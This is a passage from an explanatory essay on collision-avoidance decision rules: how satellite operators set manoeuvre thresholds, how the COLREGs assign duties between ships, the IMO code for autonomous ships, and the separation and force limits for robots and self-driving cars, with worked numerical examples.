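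Lowering the trigger helps less than one might hope. Suppose two objects are on course for a dead-centre collision and the position errors are equal in both directions. The exponential part of the formula then depends on random measurement errors and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The share of such collisions that stay below a trigger T is T divided by the highest probability the data can produce, or 2T(s/R)², where s is the position error and R is the combined radius. NASA's satellite team used to treat conjunctions above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. That trigger misses 9% of these collisions when the error is ten times the combined radius, 35% when it is twenty times, and all of them beyond about 34 times. The first two figures match the simulations by Balch and colleagues.

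They propose reversing the burden of proof. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object, large enough to contain its true position with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and moves the satellite if the two ellipsoids overlap. Balch described the standard in C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020): "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision".

### Replies to the false confidence argument

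A Bayesian can accept the false confidence theorem without seeing a problem. *The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian Reasoning* argues that if we know nothing about two satellites, we should think a collision unlikely, since collisions between any given pair are rare. Predicting a rare event takes evidence, so without it we will sometimes be surprised. This is correct about average collision rates. If the error estimates are accurate, a fleet that faces many conjunctions, each with a collision probability of 1 in 80,000, should suffer roughly one collision per 80,000 conjunctions. But Balch and colleagues ask how often the rule gives a warning when a collision is coming, and it may never do so even if the average is correct. An operator who uses the average to set the warning threshold therefore also needs the detection rate, to check whether the threshold can ever be reached.

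Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the complaint but attribute the problem to the particular calculation. They use a confidence distribution, which looks like a probability distribution but has guaranteed error rates over repeated use. In their example, objects collide if they pass within 2 units of each other, the measured miss distance is 5 units and the measurement error is 2.5. The usual method assigns a collision about 5%, and theirs assigns it 22%. When they simulated pairs that only just collide, the usual method assigned more confidence to safety as the data got worse, while theirs wrongly assigned safety more than 95% confidence in only 5% of cases.

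Their method would be very demanding as a trigger for action, though. For small objects, its confidence in a collision is close to exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the predicted miss distance and s is the error in that prediction. With a 200-metre miss and a 2,000-metre error, the confidence is 99.5%. This means that the data give almost no reason to rule out a collision, not that a collision is 99.5% likely. With the same error, the predicted miss would have to be nearly 5 kilometres to bring the figure below 5%.

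NASA's reply is mainly about that burden. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They still think operators should not move a satellite without good evidence of danger, because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks. They tested the alternatives on the conjunctions with poor data, one day before closest approach. The ordinary trigger would have required 33 manoeuvres, and the overlap of 95% ellipses would have required 335. A compromise, which uses the highest probability that better data might have produced, would have required 75. In the 200-metre example, the compromise would raise the probability from 1 in 80,000 to 9 in 10,000, and the operator would move the satellite.

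They also point out that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite was too small to track, so operators already face far more risk than they can detect. This argument is weaker, because being unable to reduce one risk is no reason to ignore another that can be reduced. The workload figures are much more persuasive, at least for satellites whose manoeuvres are expensive.

All sides seem to agree that a low probability from poor data differs from a low probability from good data, and a response ladder can treat them differently without ordering a manoeuvre for both. If the error is so large that the probability would stay below the trigger even for a direct hit, it is sensible to get more tracking data before the commitment point.

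### Starlink's lower trigger

SpaceX has chosen to move its Starlink internet satellites far more often than other operators move theirs. In its July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says it acts at a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, a trigger more than 300 times as sensitive as the usual one, and also applies criteria based on distance. From December 2025 to May 2026, its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, a yearly rate of about 36 for each older satellite and 46 for each newer one.

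On the cost-based rule, even a $100 manoeuvre would imply a loss of more than $300 million at that trigger. That is far too much for one mass-produced satellite, but it is plausible if the loss includes debris spreading among the company's roughly 10,000 others. The lower trigger also goes a long way towards solving the detection problem. For a combined radius of 10 metres, the share of direct hits that each trigger would miss is as follows:

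| Position error | Missed at 1 in 10,000 | Missed at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2% | 0.006% |
| 500 m | 50% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 m | All | 0.6% |
| 2,000 m | All | 2.4% |

As Balch and colleagues argue, no single trigger gives a constant detection rate, but the worst rate here is tolerable. These figures assume that the stated errors are accurate, and SpaceX complains that some operators publish errors far too small.

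Nearly all of these manoeuvres are unnecessary in hindsight. If the collision probability had been exactly 3 in 10 million each time, the manoeuvres together would have prevented about 0.06 collisions, or one every eight years at that pace. The true number prevented is higher, since many conjunctions must have been well above the trigger. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space-safety association, says that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" and using up fuel and working life.

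Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, warns in the same article that if each manoeuvre leaves a one-in-a-million chance of collision, a million manoeuvres leave a large total risk. He expects Starlink to reach a million as early as June 2027. The one-in-a-million figure looks too high, because a satellite left with that much risk would still be above SpaceX's trigger and would have to move again. Even at 3 in 10 million, however, a million manoeuvres would leave about a one-in-four chance of at least one collision, so a fleet may need a stricter trigger than a single satellite would.

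The filing also lists 22 occasions when a satellite failed to bring the risk down, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, the predictions of the other object's path were too poor, inconsistent or late. The other three happened because the website that distributes the warnings was down. Of the 19, eleven involved inconsistent radar predictions of objects that were generally drifting, and five of those eleven involved the same old satellite with long booms. Another five of the 19 involved newly launched satellites that had entered Starlink's orbits before anyone had properly screened them. A stricter trigger would have prevented few of the 22 failures, if any.

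Better tracking might help operators respond to sudden changes in risk. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a network that watches for passing objects through the cameras its satellites use to orient themselves by the stars. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres. The network detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX opened the service to outside operators in August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

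### Deciding who moves

If the other object is debris, the satellite has to move. If both can move, they may dodge in the same direction and make a collision more likely. Orbit has no binding rules, like those for ships, about which craft must keep clear. No country has authority there, as The Aerospace Corporation (2023) notes, so each operator decides for itself. A new ISO standard, *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026), covers how operators should assess and avoid collisions, but ISO standards bind only operators that adopt them or whose regulators do.

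A right-of-way rule would not be hard to invent. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* found that making the lighter satellite move uses less fuel than making the heavier one move, and shares the work more evenly between operators. Without such a rule, operators make private agreements. Under NASA's agreement with SpaceX, the Starlink satellite always moves, and NASA announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the plan. NASA's commitment matters as much as SpaceX's, because a satellite can only avoid another whose path it can predict.

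When another company's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision until closest approach is near, when SpaceX takes over. This leaves time for the Starlink satellite to move if the other operator does too little, and the two companies don't have to discuss every conjunction. If SpaceX cannot reach the other operator in a high-risk case, it moves its own satellite. Other operators' satellites, excluding those covered by agreements, moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

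This is a good default for dealing with any unidentified party because it works without a reply and regardless of who is in the right. It works less well when both sides adopt it. Starlink satellites recalculate their plans about every ten minutes, and if a second automated fleet did the same, both could change course before either had learned of the other's plan.

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes a shared service that NASA and SpaceX designed. Operators submit their planned paths, and the service is meant to check them against each other in under a minute. Each dangerous conjunction then goes on a shared board, where either operator can claim or refuse responsibility for it. An operator may refuse because its satellite has a broken thruster or too little time left to move. The refusal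 is still useful, because the other operator then knows to act.

The designers first wanted the service to reject any path that created a dangerous conjunction, but this would have put the burden on whichever operator submitted last and penalised those who update their predictions often. They also thought it unrealistic to expect operators in different countries to reveal private details of their fleets to a central authority and let it assign each manoeuvre. Voluntary claims avoid both problems, but they can reward delay. An operator that can move at twelve hours' notice may wait until one that needs 24 hours gives in and claims the manoeuvre. The designers rely on licensing agencies to review the records afterwards and deal with operators that shirk.

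The basic exchange worked in a trial with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre by itself to avoid a Starlink satellite. Both parties had agreed to cooperate, so the trial shows little about how the service would cope with an operator that ignores it. NASA's handbook says that operators must be able to pause or cancel any manoeuvre their satellites have planned, both for that case and for conjunctions that people are handling between themselves. It also asks for a way to suspend automatic avoidance while the other satellite moves.

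## How ships signal, give way and act when the other vessel does not

Ships, unlike satellites, have binding right-of-way rules. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters. NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022) prints their text. When two ships are on course to collide, the COLREGs usually make one the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other the stand-on vessel, which must at first hold its course and speed. The rules also cover situations where the give-way vessel does nothing.

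### From lookout to full stop

The general duties form a response ladder:

| Step | What the ship does | Trigger | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps a lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means, at a speed that leaves room to turn or stop | None: the duty is constant | 5, 6 |
| 2 | Works out whether there is a risk of collision | Another vessel is approaching | 7 |
| 3 | Makes an early, large change of course or speed | There is a risk, and this ship must give way | 8, 16 |
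| 4 | Slows down, stops or reverses its engines | A collision is otherwise likely, or the crew need more time to assess the situation | 8 |

A ship can apply the main test at step 2 without knowing what the other vessel is. If the other vessel's compass bearing does not appreciably change as it approaches, there is a risk of collision. Near a very large ship or a tow, or at close range, there may be a risk even if the bearing does change.

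At step 3, the change must be large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, so the turn also works as a signal. Rule 8 discourages a string of small corrections, but software that minimises fuel or delay will tend to choose them unless its designer rules them out.

The rules also cover de-escalation. The crew must keep checking that their action is working until the other vessel is "finally past and clear".

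Which ship gives way depends on how the two meet. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead. An overtaking ship gives way to the one it is passing until it is past and clear, even if the angle between them changes and the encounter starts to look like a crossing. Uber's software in Tempe lacked this continuity, because it started again whenever it changed its label for the pedestrian.

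### Rule 17: hold, then may act, then must act

Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed at first, so that the give-way vessel can predict its path and steer around it. If the stand-on vessel turns early, it can move into the path that the other ship has just chosen.

The stand-on vessel may act alone "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. This trigger depends only on the give-way vessel's behaviour, so the stand-on crew do not need to know whether the other watchkeeper is asleep, the steering has failed or the crew have misjudged the encounter.

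Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help prevent it, regardless of who caused the problem.

Under Rule 34, a crew who do not understand the other ship's intentions, or doubt that it is doing enough, must immediately sound at least five short, rapid blasts on the whistle, and may add flashes of light. This signal should normally come after holding course and before turning, because doubt normally comes before it is "apparent" that the other ship has failed to act. The signal isn't a condition for turning, though, and a crew who first see the danger late can signal and turn at the same time. Signalling imposes very little on the other ship, which is a good reason to require it so early.

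Two further provisions reduce the chance that both ships move and still collide. When the stand-on vessel in a crossing uses its permission to act, it should avoid turning to port (left) for a ship on its port side if it can. The give-way vessel must keep clear whatever the stand-on vessel does.

### A crossing encounter in numbers

Suppose one ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) and another east at 16 knots. They are 6 nautical miles apart, with the eastbound ship 4.8 miles west and 3.6 miles north of the other. The eastbound ship must give way because the northbound ship is on its starboard side.

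The closest point of approach is where the ships will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. Let x and y be the eastbound ship's position relative to the northbound one, and let u and w be its relative velocity, with east and north as the positive directions. The time to the closest point and the distance between the ships at that moment are

t = −(xu + yw)/(u² + w²)

d = |xw − yu|/√(u² + w²)

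Here x = −4.8, y = 3.6, u = 16 and w = −12. This gives t = 120/400 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, and d = 0, so the ships will collide. They are closing at 20 knots, a mile every three minutes, and the bearing between them stays constant.

The COLREGs set no distances for the duties in a crossing, so those below are illustrative:

| Distance apart | Time left | Eastbound ship (give-way) | Northbound ship (stand-on) |
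|---|---|---|---|
| 12 miles | 36 min | Tracks the other ship on radar | Tracks the other ship on radar |
| 6 miles | 18 min | Must make an early, large change | Must hold course and speed |
| 4 miles | 12 min | Has done nothing, and must still give way | Is in doubt, and must sound five short blasts |
| 3 miles | 9 min | Has still done nothing | May now act, but should not turn to port |
| 1 mile | 3 min | Can no longer avoid a collision alone | Must do whatever will best help |

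If the eastbound ship turns 40 degrees to starboard at 6 miles, it passes about 2.5 miles from the other. The same turn at 3 miles leaves 1.2 miles, and at 1 mile it leaves 0.4, even if the ship could turn instantly. From a collision course, halving the distance at which a ship makes a given turn halves the gap it creates. A 10-degree turn at 6 miles would leave about two-thirds of a mile, which may be enough to pass safely, but the northbound crew might not notice the turn and could start to act themselves.

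Permission to act at 3 miles is valuable because turning early leaves much more room between the ships. Suppose the northbound ship turns 90 degrees to starboard, so that both ships are heading east, and travels 0.4 miles further north while turning. If it turns when the ships are 3 miles apart, the other ship overtakes it at a distance of about 1.4 miles. If it waits until they are 1 mile apart, that distance is only 0.2 miles, or roughly 370 metres. A program that waits until it is obliged to act would therefore comply with Rule 17 but leave very little room.

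The restriction on turning to port also makes sense here. If the northbound ship turned 50 degrees to port just as the eastbound one finally made its 40-degree turn to starboard, the ships would be on opposite headings, almost bow to bow, and closing at about 28 knots.

The distance at which the northbound ship must act depends on how quickly the other ship can get clear, which the northbound crew may not know. If that takes three minutes, the duty begins at 1 mile, the same distance used in an example in *Rule 17* on ialacolreg.vercel.app, a study site for mariners. If the other ship is sluggish and needs five minutes, the duty begins at 1.7 miles. When a program can't identify the other ship, it is safer to assume that the ship turns slowly.

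A large ship's whistle carries about 2 miles, so a vessel 4 miles away may not hear the five blasts. The optional light flashes matter more at that distance.

### When a ship does not know what it has met

Under Rule 7 of the COLREGs, a crew that is unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume that there is. The rule also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information", especially from radar, so a crew cannot conclude from one or two poor radar readings that it is safe.

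Treating doubt about collision risk as danger is close to the burden of proof that Balch and colleagues propose for satellites, but it is easier to accept at sea. A satellite operator who does this moves the satellite, whereas a ship that does it brings both vessels' duties into effect, and one vessel's duty is to keep its course and speed.

Other defaults deal with doubt about the type of encounter. A ship that is unsure whether it is overtaking another must assume that it is (Rule 13). This matters when it comes up from behind on the other's starboard side, because it would be the stand-on vessel in a crossing but must keep clear if it is overtaking. The default therefore requires the ship to keep clear when it might not have the right to stand on.

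If a crew are unsure whether they are meeting another ship head-on, they must assume that they are (Rule 14) and turn to starboard. This is a good default because the turn also suits most of the alternatives. If the ships are actually crossing and the crew's ship should give way, a starboard turn is usually correct. If it should have stood on, it has moved too soon, but in a direction consistent with Rule 17. Similarly, if a sailing vessel has the wind on its port side and its crew cannot tell which side a sailing vessel to windward has the wind on, they must keep clear of it.

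The rules set no such default when a ship is unsure what kind of vessel the other is, and the vessel's type can reverse the roles. Under Rule 18, a power-driven ship must generally keep clear of a vessel that cannot manoeuvre or is fishing with gear that restricts its movement. If the eastbound ship in the example were trawling, the northbound ship would have to give way. If the northbound ship's software made it give way to every unidentified vessel, it would often turn when the other crew expected it to hold course. It is better to identify the vessel's type early, and to give way when the type is uncertain only while there is still plenty of room.

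At night, a ship's heading can be uncertain. Ships of 50 metres or more must carry white masthead lights visible at 6 miles, but the red and green sidelights that show which side is facing the observer need only be visible at 3 miles. In the example, that could leave nine minutes to confirm which ship must give way.

The roles in Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels in sight of one another. When ships in or near fog or other poor visibility cannot see each other, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has a right to stand on. A ship that detects another by radar alone must work out whether they will pass too close and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. As far as possible, it should avoid turning to port for a vessel ahead of its beam (the line straight out from its side), unless it is overtaking that vessel, and avoid turning towards a vessel level with it or behind. If its crew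 hear a fog signal that seems to come from ahead, they must slow to the minimum speed needed to steer, and stop if necessary, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision.

This arrangement suits fog because standing on is safe only if the other ship has detected its neighbour and knows it must give way, and neither crew can count on that in fog. A power-driven ship under way sounds one long blast at least every two minutes. At a closing speed of 20 knots, two ships can get up to two-thirds of a nautical mile closer between blasts.

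If visibility in the example were 2 miles, both ships would have a duty to act while they were more than 2 miles apart. They would come under Rule 17 only when they saw each other, with six minutes left. An autonomous ship has an extra difficulty because the COLREGs count vessels as in sight only if one "can be observed visually from the other", and they do not settle whether observation by camera counts.

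### What resists programming

*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 rules are written for human seafarers and lack specific, measurable quantities. A few parts are easy to quantify. A ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, where only the other ship's stern light is visible at night. But other parts require a crew to act in "ample time", pass at a "safe distance" and observe "good seamanship".

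Programmers commonly use a fixed distance instead. *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021), a path planner for autonomous vessels, checks for a risk of collision only when another vessel comes within a "Minimum Threshold Distance". But the same distance can represent very different amounts of time. Three miles is nine minutes in the example, but only four and a half for two ships meeting head-on at 20 knots each, and an hour and a half for a ship overtaking another that is 2 knots slower. Time alone isn't enough either, since a slow overtaker may be very close long before the predicted contact. A usable trigger would combine the predicted passing distance, the time until then and the present distance.

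The type of encounter is another source of disagreement. *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) defines a crossing as a meeting of vessels with headings at right angles, and a head-on encounter as one with opposite headings. The example fits these definitions, but if the eastbound ship altered course by 20 degrees, the encounter would be neither if the definitions were read literally. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) avoids this gap by treating an approach from the side as a crossing whenever it is neither head-on nor overtaking.

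The papers differ most on Rule 17, because "may" is hard to program. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) separates the permission to act from the later duty to do so. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm* requires the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre whenever the other fails to, which would turn the permission at 3 miles into an obligation. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the rule as only a permission, so the northbound ship would not be obliged to act even at 1 mile. *COLREGs-Informed RRT\* for Collision Avoidance of Marine Crafts* (2021) tells the stand-on vessel not to act unless the other is clearly breaking the rules. *VORRT-COLREGs* includes only the initial duty to hold course, and the 2022 reinforcement-learning paper covers only cases where its own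 ship gives way.

The reading that drops the later duty is the most dangerous of these. Making the ship act as soon as the permission begins is defensible, because a program needs a definite rule for handling "may" and the example shows the danger of waiting. But the test for whether the other ship has failed to act must then be strict, or the autonomous ship will keep turning across vessels that were about to give way.

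When several ships meet, one ship's duties can conflict in ways that no threshold can remove. Suppose a third vessel approaches the northbound ship from its starboard side, also on a collision course. The northbound ship has to hold its course for the eastbound vessel and turn for the third. The COLREGs assign these roles for each pair of ships, and a group of five has ten pairs. The rules provide no general ranking for when the roles conflict.

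Rule 2 leaves such cases to judgement. It permits a departure from the rules when special circumstances make one "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Literal compliance is also no defence if a crew neglected a precaution that ordinary seamanship or the circumstances required. A programmer must therefore include the exception, but a program that could apply it whenever a forbidden turn looked slightly better would soon become unpredictable.

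A workable version of Rule 2 for a program would be a necessity test. The program could depart from the other rules only if every compliant manoeuvre, including slowing and stopping, led to immediate danger and the departure did not. It would then choose the smallest departure that avoids the danger and log the reason. This gives the program less discretion than a good captain has, and it depends on the program predicting the other ships' movements correctly. But it gives an investigator something definite to check, unlike "good seamanship".

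### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships that operate by remote control or without human intervention. The code took effect on 1 July, is voluntary, and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It does not apply to warships.

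The final text of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is now public, as an annex to the report of the committee that adopted it. It was not yet available in June, so Friedman (2026) analysed a draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

Under the code, a navigation system should continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. It should be able to act in accordance with the COLREGs to avoid collisions, and an autonomous ship has no privilege over a conventional one. The system's decisions should be "timely" and based on an assessment of the risk, and its action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk.

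None of this supplies the missing numbers. "Timely" is no easier to program than "ample time", and the code does not narrow the disagreement over how to read Rule 17. Its section headed "Proportionality" is about keeping software within its approved uses, not weighing harms.

The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) noted that the February draft of the code did not specifically require systems to evaluate sounds or radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot do. The final chapter on navigation doesn't either, although it requires compliance with the COLREGs, whose lookout rule includes hearing. If the eastbound ship in the example had no crew and no microphones, it would not detect the five blasts, and the northbound crew might not know that.

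The requirements for human control are firmer. People must be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation, by means that are simple, immediate and independent of the system. Every ship has a human master, who may be ashore only if nobody is on board. Operators should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take over. In the crossing example, an operator first alerted at 1 mile would have three minutes to understand the situation, take over and act. Designers should therefore have the system alert the operator no later than the doubt signal, when twelve minutes remain.

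Friedman sees a tension between defining "autonomous" as working without human intervention and requiring constant human oversight. The code states that operation without any human interaction has limits, and that operators should always be ready to take over. In collision avoidance, the definition and the requirement conflict less than they seem to, because software can choose a manoeuvre by itself while a person keeps the power to stop it. The oversight requirement does rule out unsupervised ships.

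If a ship moves outside the conditions it was approved for, it should enter a predefined "fallback state" that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. A ship that stops and drifts by choice may still have to give way, because the COLREGs release a ship from its usual duties only if it is unable to manoeuvre, or in certain other listed cases. The fallback state therefore needs its own rule for approaching traffic.

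The code is due to become mandatory, but the date has moved before. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a planned date of 1 January 2028. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest expected date for adoption and 1 January 2032 for entry into force. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

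Before then, governments are supposed to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. In May, the committee's working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the task passed to the December 2026 session. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) adds that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code even if the evidence-gathering is incomplete. For Rule 17, the most useful evidence would be records of encounters in which the other ship failed to give way, including the distance between the vessels when the autonomous one signalled and when it turned.

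## How robots and cars slow and stop near people

A factory robot may have only a few tenths of a second before its moving arm hits someone reaching into its path, whereas a ship's crew may have a quarter of an hour to decide what to do about another vessel. The engineers who install the robot therefore have to decide in advance how it will respond. Their main reference is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition took nearly eight years to prepare, according to The Robot Report, and absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

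Engineers have two main ways to protect someone near a moving robot. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must slow down and stop before it can touch anyone. Under power and force limiting, it may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below set limits.

### Keeping a distance that depends on speed

Separation monitoring requires the robot to have stopped by the time a person could reach it. The engineer therefore adds up everything that can close the gap between them:

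D = h(r + s) + vr + B + C + Zp + Zr

Here h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, r is the time the robot takes to react, and s is the time it then takes to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, which takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop:

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
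| h(r + s) | The person's approach while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| vr | The robot's travel while reacting | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| B | The robot's travel while stopping, if it brakes evenly | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m (illustrative) |
| Zp + Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.06 m (illustrative) |
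| D | Protective separation distance | 1.15 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. An arm that stops faster can therefore work much closer to people, mainly because they have less time to approach it before it stops.

The speed, stopping time and stopping distance used to calculate a separation have to be consistent with one another. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 metres, before sensor allowances, for a commercial robot arm that moves at 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres. But an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 25 centimetres, which raises the separation to about 0.44 metres.

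If sensors measure the person's distance continuously, the robot can use the formula in reverse and calculate the fastest speed it may keep, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). Let a be the braking rate (3.3 metres per second squared in the example) and let C now include the measurement errors. Then

v = √(h² + (ar)² + 2a(D − C)) − ar − h

| Distance to the person | Fastest permitted speed |
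|---|---|
| 1.15 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.42 m | Stopped |

This is a response ladder with almost continuous steps. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a coarser version, in which the robot moves at full speed in a green zone, slows in a yellow zone and stops in a red zone. The step-down rule is simple if the robot can measure where the person is, because it can speed up again as they retreat. Many factories instead surround the robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when anything crosses them.

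A light curtain reacts the same way to a technician, a trolley or a falling box. Treating them all as people causes a short pause each time, but someone could lose a hand if the system mistook a person for an object. Engineers therefore assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when they can't measure the approach speed. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes this figure from ISO 13855, another machine-safety standard.

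Identifying the intruder before reacting would require a larger separation distance, because the gap closes at 2.6 metres per second while the software identifies it. Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. Recognising a person took 1.25 seconds on average in the earlier tally, which would add more than 3 metres.

The formula uses walking speed, but someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres while the example robot reacted and stopped, and would reach the arm while it was still moving. If people might run near a robot, the engineer needs to use a higher speed in the formula or add a barrier. Outside a factory, treating every intruder as a person also lets anyone halt a robot by standing in front of it.

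### Limiting the force of contact

Force limiting starts from the assumption that the robot will hit someone. The body part it hits compresses like a spring, and the force peaks when the spring has absorbed the energy of the impact. If F is the largest acceptable force and k is the stiffness of the body part, the spring can absorb F²/2k. The energy of the impact is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they meet and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part: μ = MR·MH/(MR + MH). Setting the two energies equal gives the fastest acceptable speed:

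v = F/√(μk)

If the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses of the arm and torso are 10 and 40 kilograms (all illustrative values), then μ is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.31 metres per second. With an effective mass of 2.5 kilograms, the arm could move at 0.58 metres per second, so a lighter arm can work faster at the same level of risk.

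The formula describes a brief blow. If the arm traps a hand against a table, its motors can keep pushing, so the robot must also limit how hard they push. A sharp tool concentrates the force on a small area and may exceed the pressure limit even at low speed.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) notes that ISO/TS 15066 has a table of force limits for different parts of the body. When an engineer can't predict whether the robot arm will hit a forearm or a face, the safe choice is the lowest limit for any part within reach. The force limit is a numerical proportionality rule, because someone has decided in advance how hard the robot may hit a worker so that it can keep working.

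Engineers can also combine the two protections, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) is one attempt to do so. In the example, separation monitoring slows the arm to below 0.31 metres per second once the person is within about 0.6 metres. An arm that also meets the force limits could hold that speed as the person came closer, whereas separation monitoring alone would stop it at 0.42 metres.

### What cars assume about other drivers

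Cars cannot keep this kind of distance from everyone. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time a person can walk 4 metres. Under the robot rule, the car would have to slow down for anyone less than 4 metres to the side of its path, which on most city streets means nearly everyone on the pavement. Designers of driverless cars therefore have to make assumptions about how people will behave.

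Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules proposed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, makes those assumptions explicit. For one car following another, *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the minimum gap as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

The rear car has speed v and response time ρ. During that time it might accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car has speed u and can brake at a rate of up to B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels while it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

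Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for up to half a second before it responds, then brakes at 5. The front car can brake at 8. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
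| The rear car takes a full second to respond | 44 m |
| The thing in front is stationary | 54 m |

The bottom row matters most for unidentified obstructions. The robot formula adds the distance the person covers while approaching, whereas the car formula subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop. The subtraction is justified only if the thing in front is a moving vehicle. If the software can't confirm this, it should omit the subtraction and keep the 54 metres.

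*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the following car can stop in time if it keeps the RSS distance and both cars stay within the assumed limits. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake, and they share responsibility. The proof does not cover a front car that brakes harder than assumed or a rear car that can't brake as hard as assumed on a wet road. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, also excludes freak events such as a comet strike. Under the rules, the car is not responsible for a crash caused by such an event or by another driver's reckless cut-in.

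Critics object that RSS relies too much on other drivers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says that nobody would collide if everyone followed the rules, but that it is unrealistic to expect all drivers to do so all the time. It still finds RSS useful for deciding who was responsible for a collision. The objection is not decisive, because RSS does not aim to prevent every accident. Its goal, according to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), is that the car will not cause one.

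Suppose a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same 45 mph and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the driverless car takes half a second to respond. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it will hit the other car, and the other driver will be at fault under RSS. Braking at 8 would just avoid the collision. A response ladder should therefore make the car brake harder than RSS requires whenever that would prevent a crash, much as a stand-on ship must eventually act regardless of who caused the problem.

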